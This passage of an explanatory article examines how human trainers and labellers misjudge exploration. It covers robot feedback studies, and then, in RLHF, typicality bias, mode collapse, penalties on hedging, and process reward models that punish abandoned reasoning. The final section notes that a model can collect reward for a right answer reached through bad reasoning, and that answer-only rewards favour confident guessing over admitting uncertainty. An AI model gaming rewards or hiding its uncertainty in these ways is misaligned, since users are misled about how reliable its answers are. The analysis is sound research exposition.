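Both charts significantly increased the amount of feedback. The group that saw the agent's uncertainty gave nearly five times as much feedback as the group without a chart, yet its agents had the lowest average score. No group's final scores differed significantly from those of the group without a chart, so the study doesn't show that the uncertainty chart made agents worse, but it also gives no sign that the extra feedback helped.

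The two charts seem to have encouraged different kinds of training. Dividing average feedback by the average number of pieces gives a rough rate for each group. People who saw the uncertainty chart gave about 1.3 times as much feedback per piece as those with no chart. People who saw the performance chart gave about 0.4 times as much, though they trained for much longer.

The formula behind the uncertainty chart suggests a reason. Li and colleagues measured how far the current board was from the three most similar boards on which the agent had received feedback:

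$$U=0.55\,d_1+0.30\,d_2+0.15\,d_3$$

If those distances are 2, 4 and 10, the uncertainty is 3.8. Feedback on the current board adds a distance of 0, so the three nearest become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. The bar falls by the same amount whether the trainer approves or disapproves, rightly or wrongly.

Li and colleagues suspected that trainers were trying to lower the uncertainty bar rather than improve the agent. When they mapped the boards on which people had given feedback, they found that the uncertainty group had covered a much wider range, including many boards stacked high in the middle that probably taught the agent little. Trainers in this group who kept to a narrower range had better agents. The explanation fits these patterns, but they arrived at it after seeing the unexpected scores, and they did not measure whether individual judgements were correct.

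More feedback helps only if it is accurate enough. In the earlier example, a trainer who undervalued corridor B gave it −2.2 when it should have received +5. If a chart persuades that trainer to respond five times as often, the robot will learn to avoid B sooner.

### Showing teachers what the robot took from a lesson

A teacher can also be wrong about what a robot has learned. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tested feedback that alerts teachers when this happens. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a Sudoku-like puzzle with tokens that varied in shape, colour and size. In each of 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed, in up to ten words, what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens. Three blue ones taught it "blue", and three of different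 colours taught it that colours must differ.

A language model compared the typed intention with what the robot had learned. The mismatch score was

$$S=1-\frac{\text{concepts both intended and learned}}{\text{concepts learned}}$$

with a score of 1 if the robot had learned nothing. If the teacher wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens, the robot learned "small", and the score was 1. In another of their examples, the teacher wants to teach that both shapes and colours must differ, but only the colours do. Richter and colleagues give a score of 0.5, although their formula gives 0, because it counts what the robot learned and leaves out what it missed.

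There were three groups of 50 people. The first received feedback based on the mismatch score and taught the robot an average of 10.52 of about 13 concepts. The second was told only whether the robot had learned something and averaged 9.54, while the third received neither and averaged 8.88. The first group clearly did better than the third (p = 0.003), but its lead over the second only just reached significance in a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

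People who received mismatch feedback did not feel they understood the robot any better. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, they averaged 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. Richter and colleagues suggest they may have taught better because they got no praise when the robot learned something they had not intended. If so, people can improve their teaching without learning how the robot works.

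Their robot did not explore, and people taught it by demonstration rather than by judging its actions. But a similar check could help a trainer who disapproves when the delivery robot turns round in corridor B. The trainer might mean "don't hesitate", while the robot learns to avoid B. If the screen showed that the robot was now less likely to enter B, the trainer could correct the misunderstanding before the next delivery.

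### Labelling a trial as a trial

None of these displays directly shows that an action was exploratory. An epsilon-greedy robot could easily do this with a light marked "trying something", because its program can detect when a random pick differs from the greedy action. The light should stay on for the whole detour, because even when the robot's turn into B is random, its turn back a metre later is usually greedy. If only the first turn were labelled, the change of direction might look even more like confusion.

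An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule has no separate random mode, so it has no specific moment to turn on the light. It could instead show how it chooses between its options, for example that it rates A higher but takes B on 12% of trips. This is more accurate than a light but harder to understand at a glance.

The closest evidence is Walker and colleagues' study of curious robots, in which a robot that explained its detour regained only part of its lost competence rating. The robot said the detour was useful, which is more than a label would tell people. Dandekar and colleagues' driving videos influenced people's preferences by showing what an agent might be able to do, but did not explain any particular action.

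A label could correct a trainer's false belief about the robot's habits and, if it included a note that the trials would stop after training, about its future behaviour. It would not show the trainer that corridor B is a short cut. It might also discourage useful feedback. In the earlier example of a robot that usually takes A, accurate advantage feedback for B was +5. If the trainer gives no feedback because it seems unfair to judge a trial, COACH records 0, and the robot learns nothing from trying B. The trainer needs to know both that the robot was trying something and that it still needs feedback on the result.

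A test should therefore include both trials that deserve approval and trials that don't. Suppose people watch ten detours that lead to short cuts and ten that lead to locked doors. Without labels, they approve of two in each group, and with labels they approve of eight in each group. The labels make them approve of exploration much more often, but they judge ten of the twenty detours correctly both times.

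## Does the problem arise when language models are trained on human ratings?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random, usually by the Boltzmann rule at a temperature the developer sets. The same question can therefore get different answers, and this variety is the model's exploration. In RLHF, a labeller usually reads two finished answers to the same question and picks the better one.

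That labeller sees much less than someone watching the delivery robot. The labeller has no earlier behaviour to compare an answer with, so people's readiness to praise a bad dog for a mediocre step has no obvious counterpart. The answer is also complete, whereas the clip of corridor B stopped after a metre. Sampling normally continues after training, so a labeller is right to expect the finished model to keep varying its answers. People who watch a robot wander may decide that it has no goal, but they don't draw that conclusion about a language model from an odd joke. Findings about robots therefore don't transfer directly to language models.

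A labeller can still misjudge the value of a piece of text, such as an unusual but good answer, an honest "I'm not sure", or a line of reasoning that the model tries and then drops. Researchers have studied the ratings and labels given to all of these, but they did not ask labellers whether they had mistaken an exploratory attempt for an error, so the comparison with misread exploration is an analogy.

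### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that labellers favour typical text. They measured how typical an answer was by the probability it got from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained on human ratings. A high probability means that the answer resembles what people usually write.

Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which every answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They model the reward behind these ratings as

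$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability. The last term is noise that affects every answer to a prompt equally. If $\alpha$ is above 0, typical answers get extra reward for being typical. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With the first, if one answer's tokens were on average about 1.85 times as probable as the other's (a gap of one standard deviation), it had roughly a 59% chance of the higher rating.

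One of two equally correct answers may still be clearer or better organised, and clear writing is probably also more predictable. The preference also need not be a mistake. People may just like what is familiar, in which case a model that learns this gives them what they want. But they may instead mistake ease of reading for a sign of truth, and then they hold a false belief about the answer, much like the trainer who thinks corridor B is a dead end. The paper cites psychological research on both tendencies, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

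In a second check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched on correctness and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

### How much does the preference narrow the output?

RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from the model it started as. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy under the biased reward is

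$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is 5 and the probabilities become 92%, 7% and 1%. Researchers call this kind of narrowing mode collapse. Labellers then seldom see the rarer jokes, which resembles the case of the robot that almost stops visiting corridor B.

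However, the measured $\alpha$ of 0.57 cannot go straight into this formula, because it was estimated from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ is only 0.0057. With $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, which narrows the output about as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence that raters prefer typical text than that this preference is a main cause of mode collapse.

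Language models still seem able to give rarer answers after training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, a prompt that asks the model for several answers along with their probabilities raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times what an ordinary request produced. On a poetry task, the average diversity score rose from 11.4 to 21.9, while the quality score, assigned by another language model, hardly changed (61.9 and 61.0). The paper mentions richer exploration in reinforcement learning as a possible use, and a developer could use the same prompt to show labellers unusual answers. But the prompt might work regardless of what narrowed the model's output, so its success doesn't show that labellers were responsible.

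Accurate labels can also narrow the output. Suppose a base model tells two jokes equally often, and labellers correctly judge one to be 0.3 better. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies that joke's odds by $e^{3}$, or about 20, so the model tells it 95% of the time and the slightly worse joke only 5% of the time.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports two studies of why language models' output loses variety. One found that fine-tuning on example answers preserved diversity and that training on preferences then reduced it, a loss that would occur whether the labels were biased or accurate. The other traced a stock story about someone called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, so labeller error isn't needed to explain that repetition. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning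 on examples can also make output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

Some models barely explore on certain prompts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for an even choice among options, and more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some prompts, the favoured option led by more than 14 in log-odds, which is over a million to one at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 would hardly help, because the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. The paper links this lack of variety to training models to follow instructions.

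To find out how much labellers contribute to reduced variety, researchers could train one copy of a model on the original preferences and another on the same preferences with the typicality bonus removed, then compare how varied their answers are.

### What does "I'm not sure" cost?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched for expressions of uncertainty in four datasets used to train an open reward model (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). Hedges such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, so a hedged text was chosen about 47% of the time. In direct comparisons, labellers preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so labellers did not favour those either.

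The reward model's scores differed far more than the labels did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies built from common phrases. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the preference formula of Christiano and colleagues, those averages imply that a plain reply would be preferred to a hedged one 99.7% of the time. Training may have exaggerated a weak tendency in the labels, or the short replies may have been too unlike the reward model's training texts.

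Labellers may also have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. They describe no control for answer quality in the preference datasets, so differences in quality could explain some or all of the preference against hedged answers. One of the four datasets is synthetic, and the language models date from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current models.

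Still, a hedge can be valuable because the answer after it is doubtful. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues gave people 1 point for relying on a right answer, took away 1 for relying on a wrong one, and gave 0 for looking it up. In a separate test without points, people relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up about 90% of hedged ones. Relying on an answer with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 points on average. At those rates, the user loses about 0.36 points on average with the plain version and 0.04 with the hedged one, so a labeller who prefers the plain version has given the wrong label.

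A hedge warns users that an answer may be unreliable, much as Sophie's glances at the objects she was considering showed players when she needed help. If labellers mark down all hedges, training removes this warning along with the awkward phrasing. A fair test would show people reliable and unreliable answers, each with and without a hedge, and count how often they pick the version that serves the user better.

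### Do step labels punish abandoned reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their failed attempts are visible in the text. This is the closest parallel to the robot that enters corridor B and turns back. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) defines backtracking as a step in which the model recognises an error or dead end, rejects the current line of reasoning and goes back to an earlier point or starts over.

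Developers can train on such reasoning with a process reward model, which scores every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one from about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to maths problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to check and useful for reaching the solution, neutral if it met the first three conditions but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

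Lightman and colleagues wanted the model to learn to recover when an approach failed, so their labelling instructions allowed a step in the wrong direction to get the top rating if a smart person might have tried it. A step that led into an immediately obvious dead end, or round in circles, counted as bad. The researchers also withheld worked solutions from the labellers to avoid biasing them towards one route. Together, these choices are like telling the trainer in the corridor example that B may be worth trying, without saying which way the last robot went. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models beyond maths, similarly accepts a logical step that ultimately goes the wrong way.

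These rules protect a sensible attempt that fails, but not a mistake that the model later fixes. Lightman and colleagues' labellers mostly stopped at the first negative step, so a later recovery got no label. This kept labelling costs down and simplified the comparison with final-answer checks. The practice is still common. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only the position of the first wrong step, because it may be unclear what counts as correct after that. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a partial solution as wrong once it contains any error. In the default mode described in *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a guide to the annotation tool Potato, the labeller clicks the first incorrect step.

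In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), a program, not a person, labels the first wrong step and every later one negative. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), whose labels come from language models, distinguishes steps that build on an error from the point where the error stops, so a correction can count in the model's favour. It reports better results than existing open process reward models.

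Another method scores a step by counting correct final answers instead of judging the step itself. As *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes it, the model finishes the solution from a given step, and the step's label depends on whether the answer is correct. A mistake that the model recovers from in six of eight attempts scores 0.75. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this credit as misplaced and uses a model as a judge to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it.

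| Labelling method | Flawed step | Step that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Negative | No label |
| *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* | Negative | Negative |
| Finishing the solution several times | High if the model usually recovers | High if the model usually succeeds from there |
| *Beyond the First Error* | Marked as an error | Marked as the end of the error |

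Even when a labeller correctly marks a slip as negative, the score for the whole solution can still be misleading. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Suppose a six-step solution contains one slip, which the model then fixes. If the slip scores 0.1 and the other steps score 0.95 each, the product is about 0.08. A solution that reaches the wrong answer through six plausible steps at 0.8 each scores 0.26 and ranks higher. A detour of three extra steps at 0.95 each lowers the score by 14%, even if it contains no errors.

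The step labels were still useful. When a reward model trained on them picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on whether final answers were right. But Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores, so the experiment cannot show whether that model would have learned to stop trying things.

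Labellers who mark down hesitant reasoning may also be correctly predicting errors. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight language models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations. Around the middle of the reasoning, expressions of uncertainty and backtracking were more common in attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Hard questions could cause both the hesitation and the error, so this doesn't show that backtracking did harm. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that reasons internally instead of in words. The model settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher. A labeller who always treats a change of answer as a bad sign will therefore misjudge some models.

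Reward models can also misjudge detours because their training data contains few of them, even if nobody labelled a dead end unfairly. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports that existing process reward models were trained mainly on polished final responses and scored raw reasoning unreliably.

### What changes when a program checks the answer?

For many maths problems, a program can compare the model's final answer with a known one. It gives full reward for a correct answer, whether the model went straight to it or tried three dead ends first. People who see only the final answer cannot penalise dead ends either, though they can still dislike an answer that is unfamiliar or hedged.

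An answer check should also preserve more variety than human ratings do. If two correct solutions earn the same reward, the best policy in theory keeps the base model's relative odds between them, whereas a labeller who prefers familiar solutions shifts the odds towards the more typical one. Real training uses a limited number of samples and may not reach that ideal.

A model rewarded only for its final answer can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still collect the reward, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. But in a test on one small language model, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that rewarding only the steps often produced reasoning that contradicted itself. When the final answer counted for 10% of the reward, the score for valid reasoning rose from 0.22 to 0.60.

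Even where developers still use step labels, people supply fewer of them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how the cost of human labels has led researchers to use stronger language models as judges, or to estimate a step's value from how often it leads to a correct answer. A model judge may mark down dead ends as people do, especially if its instructions say to. But a developer can rewrite those instructions and relabel everything for far less than it would cost to have people relabel 75,000 solutions.

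Automatic checks do not necessarily reward a model for admitting uncertainty. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average and "I'm not sure" scores 0, so training favours guessing. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, a wrong answer loses a point, so guessing would score −0.4 on average and admitting uncertainty would be the better choice.
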